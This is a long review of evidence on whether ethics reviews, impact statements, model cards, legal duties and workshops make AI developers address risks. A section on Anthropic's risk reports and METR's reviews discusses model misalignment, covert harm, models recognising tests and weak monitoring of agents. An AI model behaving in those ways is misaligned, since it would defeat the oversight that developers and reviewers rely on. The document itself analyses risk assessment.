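Buljan and colleagues conclude that many applicants lack awareness of ethics issues in their own research. The comparison probably exaggerates this, because it leaves out the 42% of proposals that raised no issues or whose applicants had dealt with them adequately. Applicants also had a reason not to declare issues, since doing so meant writing an extra annex. Most of the issues concerned research participants, personal data, safety and work outside the EU, so the figures provide little evidence about whether scientists can foresee how society will use their results.

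### What the researchers said had changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and got responses from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who responded, 58% felt that the process had influenced their project's design. Stanford's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 77%, so the true share among similar researchers could be well under half. The interval also doesn't account for the 12 projects that didn't respond. If the review influenced none of those, the share across all 35 would be about 38%.

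In the *Q&A*, Bernstein says he was surprised that such a light process could "benefit the design of half of projects". But the survey measured only whether researchers felt influenced, which may have meant anything from adding an experiment to rewriting a paragraph.

The interviews are more informative because the researchers had to say what was different. Four of the 16 interviewed could identify a concrete change. One had changed how the team worked with local experts, and another had modified the project's approach to privacy and potential misuse. Two described larger changes, including an engineer working on buildings that support people's well-being. After what the engineer called a "pretty strong reaction" from the panel, the team was considering making privacy the main research question. Bernstein and colleagues count this as a changed question, but the engineer said only that they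 "might flip" the approach and didn't have answers yet, which is closer to a changed intention than to a design change.

Six others were too early in their research to point to a change but expected the experience to shape their work. Five saw no effect on their design. The last said the review could have changed the project if the team hadn't already collected its data, which supports asking about risks early.

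Some researchers also described changes in their safety thinking. One in medicine said the ESR had made them interested in research ethics. A psychologist hadn't known about some of the implications of the AI part of a joint project, and discussed them with a colleague because the application required a statement. Nearly all interviewees said they had thought more deeply about the consequences of their work.

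All of this evidence is self-reported, and Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They had no record of what the researchers thought or did beforehand, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The interviewers came from outside the ESR and HAI faculty, which may have made criticism easier. But everyone they interviewed had received a grant through the process, and many would presumably want to apply to HAI again.

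### Five years of running it

In the first year, researchers most consistently asked for more structure for the statement. A social scientist wanted something more helpful than a blank page, and an engineer who found the prompt too vague said it was very difficult to "poke holes in your own story". The ESR's organisers responded with fuller instructions. Stanford's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* includes a table of common risks, each with an example, a principle and a possible commitment. For surveillance by employers or governments, it suggests committing to keep all data on the user's own device and to promote that approach in papers and talks. Applicants can now find in the instructions roughly what the stress-sensing team took several rounds to work out, but a panel may have trouble telling whether they thought through the risks themselves or copied the table.

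In a letter to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) describes a case in which the examples in the prompt seem to have helped. Researchers planning an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised, while reading the examples, that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought the tool needed more protection because it would attract malicious users, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the ESR for help, although nobody had required them to, and the ESR began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

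This is the strongest example of researchers taking a risk more seriously after being asked about it, because they kept working on the problem when they could have stopped. But the people who run the ESR chose the example, and the letter doesn't describe any change to the algorithm.

By then the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, for grants worth over $67 million, and its staff had coded the risks in every proposal. Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. According to the letter, the process fosters an ethical mindset and influences researchers' later projects. However, the letter gives no figures for how many projects changed or how many commitments researchers kept, so the first-year survey and interviews remain the main evidence on that question. Bernstein and colleagues had planned to ask researchers for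 an update in their annual grant reports, which could provide such figures.

The review takes a lot of professors' time. Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff or junior researchers could screen out about half the proposals before faculty saw them. In the letter, the organisers suggest that a national funder could save effort by adding one or two reviewers to its existing panels. In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) worry that a review covering hundreds or thousands of proposals could become a perfunctory checklist. They also suggest extra grant money for teams whose precautions are expensive. This would address a weakness of the original scheme, since a researcher who has to recruit 200 more people for a fairness test needs money to do it.

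According to Stanford's *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023), several large technology companies were using the ESR as a model, and the European Commission's ethics service was learning about the process. HAI has kept the requirement, and its *2026 Seed Grants* lists the ESR's recommendations as the last of seven selection criteria.

### The statement, the panel and the money

Every researcher in the evaluation wrote a statement, knew that a panel would read it, and needed approval to get the money. The evaluation had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much each of these factors contributed, or how much researchers would have done about risks without any of them. AI ethics was prominent in 2020, and some teams would surely have thought about privacy anyway.

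Writing the statement got some people thinking before the panel had responded. One engineer's team spent two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology" because they knew a panel would read the result and didn't want to seem to have missed something obvious. They might have spent ten minutes on it if they had expected no one to read it, so even this effect seems to have depended partly on the panel.

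The clearest changes followed the panel's comments. The well-being project reconsidered its main question after the panel reacted, and the stress-sensing team made its commitment only after repeated questions. Among researchers who had to respond to the panel, 67% said the review had influenced their design, compared with 58% of everyone who replied. That gap is small, and those researchers' projects probably had more to change, because the panel had picked the ones that worried it most.

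Making funding conditional on the review mainly ensured that people took part. All survey respondents said they would submit a project to the ESR again, but among those whose projects had passed without a reply, 37% would do so only if required. A voluntary review would presumably lose many of these people, along with others who were less interested from the start. Holding back the grant also gave researchers a reason to answer the panel's questions, though not necessarily to agree with them. One engineer who went through several rounds thought the last questions were busywork that would never change the research, but answered them anyway.

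It is unclear how much the threat of losing a grant mattered, because the panel supported every project in the first year, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several. A team that the ESR turned down could also look for money elsewhere. Researchers mostly accepted that the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, but some engineers worried that it might block important research because of speculative harms. If the researchers and the panel can't agree, HAI's leadership decides.

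Funders also have less leverage once they have paid out the money. The European Research Council keeps some by writing commitments into the grant contract for projects with complex ethical issues. In Buljan and colleagues' data, the council's grant winners had to meet about three-quarters of the experts' requirements before signing, whereas researchers in the EU's fellowship and training schemes could leave over 99% until after signing.

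HAI could separate some of these effects without exempting anyone from review. It could give half its applicants the ESR instructions while they were still planning their research, and the other half only after they had submitted a plan. Outside experts could then compare the plans without knowing which group each came from. Any difference would come from the statement and the expectation of a review, since the panel would not yet have commented. For low-concern projects, HAI could send the panel's comments to a random half immediately and to the rest six months later. It could also release some of those grants before the researchers had replied to the panel, to see whether they still replied. It would be simpler to start by reading the papers from projects that finished years ago and checking whether the researchers did what they had promised.

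## Risk statements in papers, model cards and company reports

In 2020 NeurIPS asked more than 9,000 teams of authors a question much like Stanford's, but almost none of them got a reply from an ethics adviser. The statements in the accepted papers are public, as are the warnings developers post with their models and the risk reports some AI companies publish. Researchers can use these documents to study far more developers than in any experiment. But they see only what developers chose to write, so they cannot distinguish a developer who worried about a harm and left it out from one who never thought of it.

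### From a statement to a checklist

The broader impact statement of 2020 didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers with very theoretical papers could write that it didn't apply to them. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that researchers got mixed messages about the risk of rejection. The organisers wrote in one place that they would not reject a paper solely for its statement, and in another that they might reject papers on ethical grounds.

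A year later, new organisers dropped the separate section, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors instead filled in a checklist, mostly about good scientific practice, that included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The discussion could go anywhere in the paper and now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page for it, but authors could use that page for more results.

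The checklist has since grown. In the 2025 version, authors state whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts, and whether it describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They answer yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. The organisers reject papers that lack a checklist but accept "no" with a reasonable explanation, so authors can meet the requirement without naming any harm.

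### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and analysed them mainly by counting words. The average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest ran to 4,337 words. The researchers read the 361 shortest statements and concluded that 185 authors or teams, about 10%, had opted out. Theory authors had permission to opt out, but only a quarter did, compared with 2% of applications authors.

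Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" to find out whether authors discussed harms as readily as benefits. About 90% of statements contained at least one positive word and 80% at least one negative word, with averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. The 80% is the closest available figure for the share of authors who named a harm, but it is only a rough guide. An author who writes that police could use a method to track protesters has named a harm without using a negative word, while the count might include a passing reference to "negative" test results. The researchers call the measure a crude proxy.

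Nanayakkara and colleagues read statements instead of counting words, taking the papers in random order. One researcher grouped passages into themes, which all three then discussed. They stopped after 300 statements, when new ones were adding little. Efficiency came up in 30% of statements, bias or fairness in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. Only 6% mentioned effects on jobs and productivity, and 6% mentioned effects on the media, such as fake images. These figures cover benefits as well as harms. The 19% for privacy includes teams that said their method protects it, so the share who were worried about privacy may be far smaller.

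Many statements were too vague to be useful. Some authors described only benefits, or only what their work would do for other researchers. Others wrote a paragraph of benefits and ended with a caveat, such as that any method of this kind could have military applications. One team argued that its paper was unlikely to help anyone misuse an existing capability because it only improved that capability. That may be true of almost any single paper, but many small improvements can together make a technology much easier to misuse.

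A few authors were much more specific. One team developed an algorithm to help community health workers decide which patients to contact. It warned that because the algorithm could plan for thousands of cases at once, health services might be encouraged to replace the workers with automated calls and texts. A health service could act on that warning, for instance by deciding in advance which patients must hear from a person.

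Authors seldom specified who should address a harm. About 64% of the statements mentioned who might be affected, often just by naming a field such as healthcare. Only 24% indicated who should take precautions, often practitioners, companies or policymakers who had not helped write the paper. Another 7% recommended a precaution without assigning it to anyone.

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports an online survey of 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. A large majority spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, and about 84% wrote it without help from outside the team. More than three-quarters believed that reviewers had ignored it. The survey was small and open to anyone who saw the link, so its percentages are only a rough guide.

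The requirement did get authors to write about consequences they would otherwise have left out. Nanayakkara and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of influential machine-learning papers, which found that authors hardly ever mentioned harms or benefits to society. This is an effect on the first level, in that authors named more risks. The requirement was unlikely to change designs, because the organisers announced it when many projects were already well advanced, and most statements were about finished work. Authors might still have chosen their next project differently, but Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it was too early to tell and suggested interviewing authors later.

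The switch to a checklist also made its effect harder to measure. Researchers could extract the 2020 statements automatically because the statements had their own heading. Ashurst and colleagues warned that, from 2021, anyone repeating the analysis would have to search whole papers for discussions of harm. Neither content analysis covers 2021 or later, so neither can show whether authors wrote less once they had more freedom.

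### Warnings copied from model to model

Model cards give some idea of what developers write about risks when they aren't required to. A model card is a page that documents an AI model, including its purpose and limitations. Developers post them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The site provides a template with a space for risks but doesn't enforce any standard. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) downloaded every card on the site in July 2024 for *The AI Model Risk Catalog*.

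| Model cards | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a section on risks or limitations | 64,116 | 14% |
| Naming at least one risk | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| With distinct risk text, counting copies once | 2,672 | 0.6% |

Developers published almost 53,000 model cards that contained only the template's request for information about risks and no answer to it.

One researcher in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey predicted that impact statements would "become pro forma with time", because authors would borrow from earlier papers. On Hugging Face, 96% of risk sections were exact duplicates. Some copying is sensible, since many developers post slightly modified versions of a well-known model that probably share its faults. But modification can create new risks. If the CV-screening company adapts a general language model to score applicants, the original model's card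 won't cover risks related to career gaps.

Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the risks from the distinct texts, then removed duplicates by hand, leaving 2,863 risks. Some were as vague as "makes mistakes". Others almost certainly came from people who had tested the model, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) or a bias towards "anime female characters".

The researchers also had a set of cards from 2022. In the two years between the sets, the number of cards grew about fourteenfold, while the share with a risk section fell from 17% to 14%. The average length of the distinct risk sections also fell, from 883 characters to 760. Individual developers may not have become less careful, because the site's growth brought in many people modifying other people's models. But developers still didn't generally write about risks after two more years of seeing the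 template.

### Developers' warnings compared with reported harms

Rao and colleagues then compared the model cards with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository contains 967 risks taken from 43 frameworks, written mostly by researchers. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm and had 869 incidents by January 2025. Rao's team sorted all three collections into the same seven categories, mostly with GPT-4o.

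Developers wrote mainly about bias and toxic content, which made up 44% of the risks they mentioned and 27% of incidents, and about technical failures and limitations, which made up 37% of the risks they mentioned and 24% of incidents. The share of mentions and the share of incidents differ more in the remaining categories.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
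| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers tend to overlook malicious use, especially fraud. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The closest entry in the catalogue is a warning that a video model "outputs realistic faces", a capability most of its users would want.

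The percentages are hard to compare directly. The incident database probably understates harms such as a CV tool ranking an applicant too low, because the applicant will rarely find out, whereas journalists report deepfake scams. About 62% of the models on Hugging Face were language models, while the incidents also involve robots and image generators. Rao and colleagues also counted copied warnings, so a sentence that appears on a thousand cards counts a thousand times. When they tested GPT-4o's sorting on the MIT collection, most of its disagreements with human coders involved malicious use, misinformation or technical failures, partly because those categories overlap.

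Even so, these problems probably don't explain the whole difference between 4% and 22%. Developers seem to write about a model's errors and neglect what people might do with a model that works well. Most participants in the Farsight trial did the same at first.

### Legal duties to identify risks

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to identify "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act classes tools that filter job applications as high-risk, so the CV-screening company would have to comply if it sold its product in Europe. It would have to manage the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse throughout the product's life. Misuse here means use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour, such as a busy client automatically rejecting everyone who scores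 below 60.

Article 9 goes further than NeurIPS did by also requiring the company to reduce the risks, test the product and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For hiring tools, though, the company generally checks its own compliance. Authorities can ask for its documents, but no outside body has to approve them before the product goes on sale.

The duty was supposed to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Evidence of its effect on those products is therefore some years away.

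Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025, and they can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also agree to look for other large-scale risks in a structured way and to write scenarios of how the harm could happen. A scenario is harder to fill with stock phrases than a list, because the writer has to describe a sequence of events.

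The code also covers risk culture, which is close to what this report calls safety culture. Signatories agree to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by letting staff challenge decisions and by not rewarding excessive risk-taking. One suggested sign of success is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Such a survey comes closer to measuring safety culture than any list of risks could, because it might reveal worries that staff have kept to themselves, though the company would be running the survey on itself.

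California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, the most powerful kind, to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their assessment when they release a new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and neither law covers harms such as an unfair ranking of job applicants.

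### Outsiders test Anthropic's account

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had begun writing longer reports before these laws applied. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describe the first as practice for obligations the company might later take on under its own safety policy, and conclude that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but not fully negligible. The company published the report with an internal review and an outside one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic shared drafts with the reviewers and revised the report several times during the review.

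The longest part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic sets out its argument as eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at causing harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. This format gives critics particular claims to dispute, unlike a seven-sentence impact statement.

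Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. People made this sort of judgement badly in the fault-tree experiment. Anthropic does list some reasons for doubt elsewhere in the section. Models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

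Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

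Despite the shared conclusion that the risk is low, the disagreement about why matters for the next model. Good safeguards might continue to keep the risk low, but if it is low only because current models are too weak, it could rise with the next improvement in their abilities, and the company might not notice.

The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their own access was limited to the company's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions in response to its comments.

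METR had much more access when it examined another section of the report, on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed a threshold intended as an early warning.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the reviewers extra access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore can't check much of the evidence themselves and have to trust METR, which is better than having to trust Anthropic about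 its own models.

Reviews like these can change what a company writes. METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then prepared an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. A better-argued report is useful to readers, but the criticism would count as prompting a design change only if it also led the company to alter its models or safeguards.

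### What a document reveals about its author

Omissions are especially hard to interpret. Prunkl and colleagues note that employers have reasons to play down risks that could hurt sales or lead to lawsuits, so authors may stick to minor risks that don't threaten their employer. An engineer at the screening company might worry constantly about career gaps, but a lawyer might delete the sentence about them. A researcher who counted the harms in the published document would then miss the engineer's concern.

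The risks that authors do include can also mislead, because authors may have copied them from a guide, an earlier paper or, increasingly, an AI model's suggestions. The most informative sentences are those that would be hard to write without examining the product. Anyone can write that a language model may be biased, but a developer who reports that it fails on texts longer than 128 tokens has probably tested it. But testing for a technical fault doesn't show that the developer feels responsible for what happens to other people.

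It is also hard to tell whose thinking a document represents when a large team produced it. The longest NeurIPS statement, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. OpenAI had therefore assigned people to think about harm, which is a better sign of safety culture than a well-phrased paragraph but doesn't show what the engineers who trained the model believed. The conference may not have prompted this work, because OpenAI had already delayed the full release of an earlier model in 2019 over fears of misuse.

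Admissions that make the author look bad are stronger evidence than reassurances. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out several from Anthropic's August 2026 report, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources. He thinks the company didn't have to disclose these, and a company that was only filling in a form would presumably have left them out. These admissions still don't show that the account is complete, since METR's reviewers had seen less flattering examples that weren't in the public version.

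### Box-ticking and its defenders

Prunkl and colleagues worry that a separate statement could teach researchers to treat ethics as a formality to complete after the research. They mention that UKRI dropped its compulsory "Pathways to Impact" section because it wanted applicants to make impact part of the project. More guidance doesn't necessarily help. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 92% of respondents wanted examples of good statements, but examples make copying easier. Prunkl and colleagues also warn that overly prescriptive guidance could produce boilerplate.

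The charge of box-ticking fits the model cards well, since tens of thousands of developers didn't replace the template's text. It fits the NeurIPS statements less well because, although many were short, an author who has proved how fast an algorithm converges may have little to say about society. Box-ticking also takes fairly little time. If all 9,000 teams had spent two hours on their statements, the total would have been about ten years of one person's working time across the whole field. A greater danger than the lost time is that readers mistake a completed form for a careful assessment.

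One defence is that even mediocre statements build norms, because authors who have to discuss harm every year gradually come to see it as part of their job. The theory authors who wrote statements they could have skipped offer some support, and another large conference, EMNLP, introduced its own ethics requirement in 2021. But the trend in model cards is evidence against this defence, and filling in a form can't settle disagreements within a field. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 paper whose authors used thousands of people's browsers to test websites for a study of internet censorship, without those people's knowledge or consent. After long debate, the conference published the paper with a note flagging the ethical problem. Debates like that may do more to form a norm than hundreds of uncontroversial statements.

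The other defence is that other people can check a written claim, and the evidence for this is better. METR could find the weak points in Anthropic's argument because the company had written it down. But METR's reviewers also had time, expertise, some access to unpublished material and the freedom to disagree in public. Hardly any NeurIPS author had such a reader, since the ethics advisers assessed only 13 papers, and most model cards have probably never had one.

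Making the documents legally binding gives outsiders more power to hold a company to its word, but may also affect what the company is willing to write. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic has added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its safety policy, with nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends this as necessary for flexibility. A company that can be fined for breaking a published promise has good reason to promise only what it is sure it can deliver. Its framework might then constrain it more than a voluntary report would, while revealing less about what its staff fear.

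## Repeated questioning inside laboratories and companies

Unlike a form, a person in the room can ask a developer to clarify a vague answer, and return a week later to find out what she did about the risk. Social scientists, ethicists and security researchers have tried this in laboratories and companies, where they can see decisions while people are still making them. But nearly all of them evaluated their own visits, and the people they questioned had usually agreed to take part.

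### A social scientist in the laboratory

Erik Fisher developed socio-technical integration research, or STIR, while he was a member of a nanoscale engineering laboratory. In STIR, a social scientist or humanities scholar joins a laboratory, typically for 12 weeks, and regularly talks with its researchers about the decisions they are making. The underlying method is called midstream modulation because it takes place between funding a project ("upstream") and putting its results to use ("downstream").

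The visitor and the researcher go through each decision in four parts: the opportunity, the considerations, the alternatives and the possible outcomes. Suppose an engineer at the CV-screening company has to decide how the model should handle missing employment dates, which she sees as a matter of tidying data. The opportunity is to fix a field that keeps causing errors, and her considerations are speed and accuracy. The alternatives are to count the missing years as zero experience, to ignore them, or to ask the applicant. When the visitor asks about outcomes, without asking for a list of harms, the engineer works out that counting the years as zero would push parents and people who have been ill down the ranking.

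Fisher expects researchers to change in stages. At first, social factors influence a decision whether or not the researcher notices. Then she starts to notice them, and finally she may take them into account on purpose. In his first study, Fisher tried only to make researchers aware that they had choices, but one researcher altered several decisions as a result. The STIR project later placed social scientists in more than 30 university and company laboratories in a dozen countries.

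*Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) describes a case at DSM, a Dutch company with over 22,000 employees. Steven Flipse interviewed five researchers who were developing a micro-organism to make a chemical from renewable materials instead of oil. He interviewed each of them about their decisions ten times, roughly once a week, and asked a fixed set of questions before and after. He added an economic perspective to the usual technical and social ones, since a company has to sell what it makes.

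In the first interview, the lead geneticist couldn't name any ethical or social issue he had come across in the past year. Three months later, he readily mentioned objections to genetic modification and said that he and Flipse had discussed them at length. He had clearly learned something, but he may just have learned which topics interested Flipse.

The clearest change in his behaviour concerned a conference. DSM's business department had stopped him from presenting a poster because it didn't want to reveal the technology. At first he argued that other scientists should know about the work, and later that the company needed to convince the market that its process was greener. By the last interview he had permission to speak. However, Flipse had also discussed the matter with the executives and the team leader, so the geneticist's new argument may not have been what persuaded them.

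Others made changes too. The head of fermentation organised a symposium for colleagues on communicating results, including the project's environmental benefits. Another researcher decided to gather information about sustainability to persuade managers to use a particular machine. Neither action changed the product to prevent a harm. The conversations also covered how to keep modified organisms inside the factory, but the changes that Flipse and colleagues list for that researcher concern sustainability. Sustainability was already one of the project's selling points, so it was an easier test than a worry that might have delayed the product.

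All five researchers said afterwards that the conversations had become part of their work, though most had considered them an extra beforehand. That suggests a change in what they felt responsible for, but it could also mean that they enjoyed the company. The geneticist said that talking to Flipse for an hour every week had been "a lot of fun". Flipse and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have learned to give desirable answers and could slip back into old habits once the visits stopped. They didn't return to check. DSM's managers saw the value for individuals but had hoped for a clearer benefit to the whole company.

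### Moral imagination workshops at Google

An engineer who comes to worry about a harm still has to convince her colleagues. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, point out that a habit can survive in a group even when its members no longer privately support it, because each assumes that the others do. They therefore designed a workshop for whole teams at Google, where most of the researchers worked. The workshop aims to get engineers to see the moral consequences of their technology as part of their job.

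The workshop usually takes one or two days. The team first describes the values behind its work, then reads a story written for that team about its technology 5 or 10 years in the future. The story ends on a cliffhanger, and team members argue about it in the roles of users, regulators, affected communities or people with bad intentions. Keeling, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams*, call this a technomoral scenario. The team also brainstorms harms using a list of categories and works through conflicts between values. Finally, it writes "responsibility objectives", such as an investigation or a design change, for its ordinary planning documents.

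From 2019 to 2025, Google's facilitators ran more than 70 of these workshops with about 1,000 participants. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) analyses the facilitators' notes, observations of ten workshops, and interviews with facilitators and some participants. It mainly examines why engineers take some workshops seriously and dismiss others, and it identifies 23 ways a workshop can fail.

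Several of these failures concern team culture. In one workshop, a senior manager presented the project's ethics as a justification for decisions he had already made, and posted his own reflections in the chat while everyone else was supposed to be thinking alone. The junior engineers hardly spoke. The facilitators then had people write down their answers before anyone talked, as in a pre-mortem, and invited junior members by name to contribute. By the afternoon the junior engineers were openly challenging the manager's account. But they did so under conditions the facilitators had created, and might have fallen silent again at the next ordinary meeting.

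Other participants discussed ethics willingly but thought somebody else was responsible, making remarks such as "that's a policy decision". Teams that got on well sometimes had less thorough discussions because they agreed too quickly. Teams close to a launch might postpone the workshop, even though this was when they most needed it.

Writing down objectives at the end of a workshop seems to have mattered a great deal. When teams put responsibility objectives into their planning documents, the facilitators saw signs of continued attention in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general discussion "typically left little trace". This fits the password experiments, in which developers responded to specific requirements, but the teams that wrote good objectives may also have been the ones that cared most. One team did shelve its draft objectives after a corporate restructuring,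 although a presentation and internal website it had made continued to prompt discussion in neighbouring teams.

None of this measures how often the workshops changed a product or a team's habits. In 2023 Lange and colleagues wrote that they were studying the method's effectiveness in separate work. Three years later, they still had no formal outcome measures and had followed up with teams only where possible. They describe their findings as practitioners' hypotheses and say they can't rule out self-serving judgements by facilitators. With 70 workshops, Google had enough teams for a controlled trial, so it is disappointing that there wasn't one.

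### Threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command

Security researchers have an easier task because computers record many of the outcomes they care about. For their paper *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling in 2017 to staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's systems. Twenty-five of its 67 employees completed the study, and none had used threat modelling in their work before.

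They attended a one-hour class on Center of Gravity, a method from military strategy, and practised it on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and a fictional online shop. Each then spent up to an hour with a researcher applying the method to their own job. In this method, a person states the objective of their work and identifies the one asset on which everything else depends. They then list what that asset needs to function, what could stop it from functioning, and who or what could cause that, including careless colleagues. Finally, they plan how to prevent it.

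On average, participants finished in 37 minutes. Together they proposed 147 measures. They said about a third were new, another third would improve existing defences, and the rest were already in place. Two of the agency's leaders, who had also learned the method, judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats but that only 16 were detailed enough to implement. One of the vaguer plans called for "better change control" without explaining it.

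A month after the researchers left, 20 participants said they used ideas from threat modelling in their daily routine. Four of the other five were too busy to do so. Twenty-one participants said they had implemented at least one measure. These are self-reports, but the agency's records support them. Within a week of the exercise, six participants had turned a wall of the main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities, which the agency worked through in two-week periods. Its leaders later made the board a formal part of project management.

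After 120 days, the agency had introduced eight kinds of protection based on the plans, and Stevens and colleagues report that all eight remained in place. Three produced results that the researchers could count.

| Measure | What the agency did | Result within 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Second login step | Added it to 80 accounts | Stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts |
| More monitoring | Put sensors on 1,331 machines | Detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
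| Outside testing | Invited security researchers to examine a web service for 24 hours | Found three unknown vulnerabilities, which the agency fixed |

This is stronger evidence than anything from DSM or Google. Staff named risks, changed the systems they were responsible for, and probably prevented some harm. The lead engineer for the sensors thought all 541 attempts could have led to successful attacks or made systems unavailable.

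It is less clear how much of this the agency would have done anyway. The study had no untrained comparison group, and most of the measures were standard and would have been recommended by any consultant. The sensors would have caught the same attempts whatever had prompted the agency to install them. Partway through the study, the city also reorganised its cybersecurity division into Cyber Command, which could have brought new priorities. Still, the agency had lacked these basic protections even though it followed the official security standards, and it introduced them soon after its staff wrote them down.

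The short exercise in the New York study also took place in an unusually favourable setting. Protecting the city's systems was the staff's job, so nobody had to persuade them that the harm was their concern. Their managers wanted the results and could pay for them. At the CV-screening company, by contrast, an engineer who proposed a test for applicants with career gaps would be asking for time and money to protect people who aren't the company's customers.

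### Security workshops for ordinary development teams

Many software teams have no security specialists and little interest in security. Charles Weir and colleagues designed workshops for such teams. *Light-touch Interventions to Improve Software Development Security* (Weir, Blair and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial with one commercial team. The trial took less than two days of a facilitator's time and half a day of the team's. The paper concludes that an intervention this small can significantly improve a team's security.

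In *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, Weir, Becker and colleagues extended the approach to three organisations, with six hours of workshops over three months. The workshops were meant to motivate developers as well as teach them techniques. The researchers interviewed participants before the workshops, immediately afterwards and a year later, and found that the improvement had lasted, including in teams that had started with little or no security experience.

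The one-year follow-up is the longest in any of these studies, and long enough for initial enthusiasm to fade. But the same researchers ran the workshops and judged the results, and they compared each team only with its own past. Teams often learn about security over a year anyway, from a customer's complaint or a competitor's data breach. Interviews also can't replace inspecting the software, as the password experiments showed.

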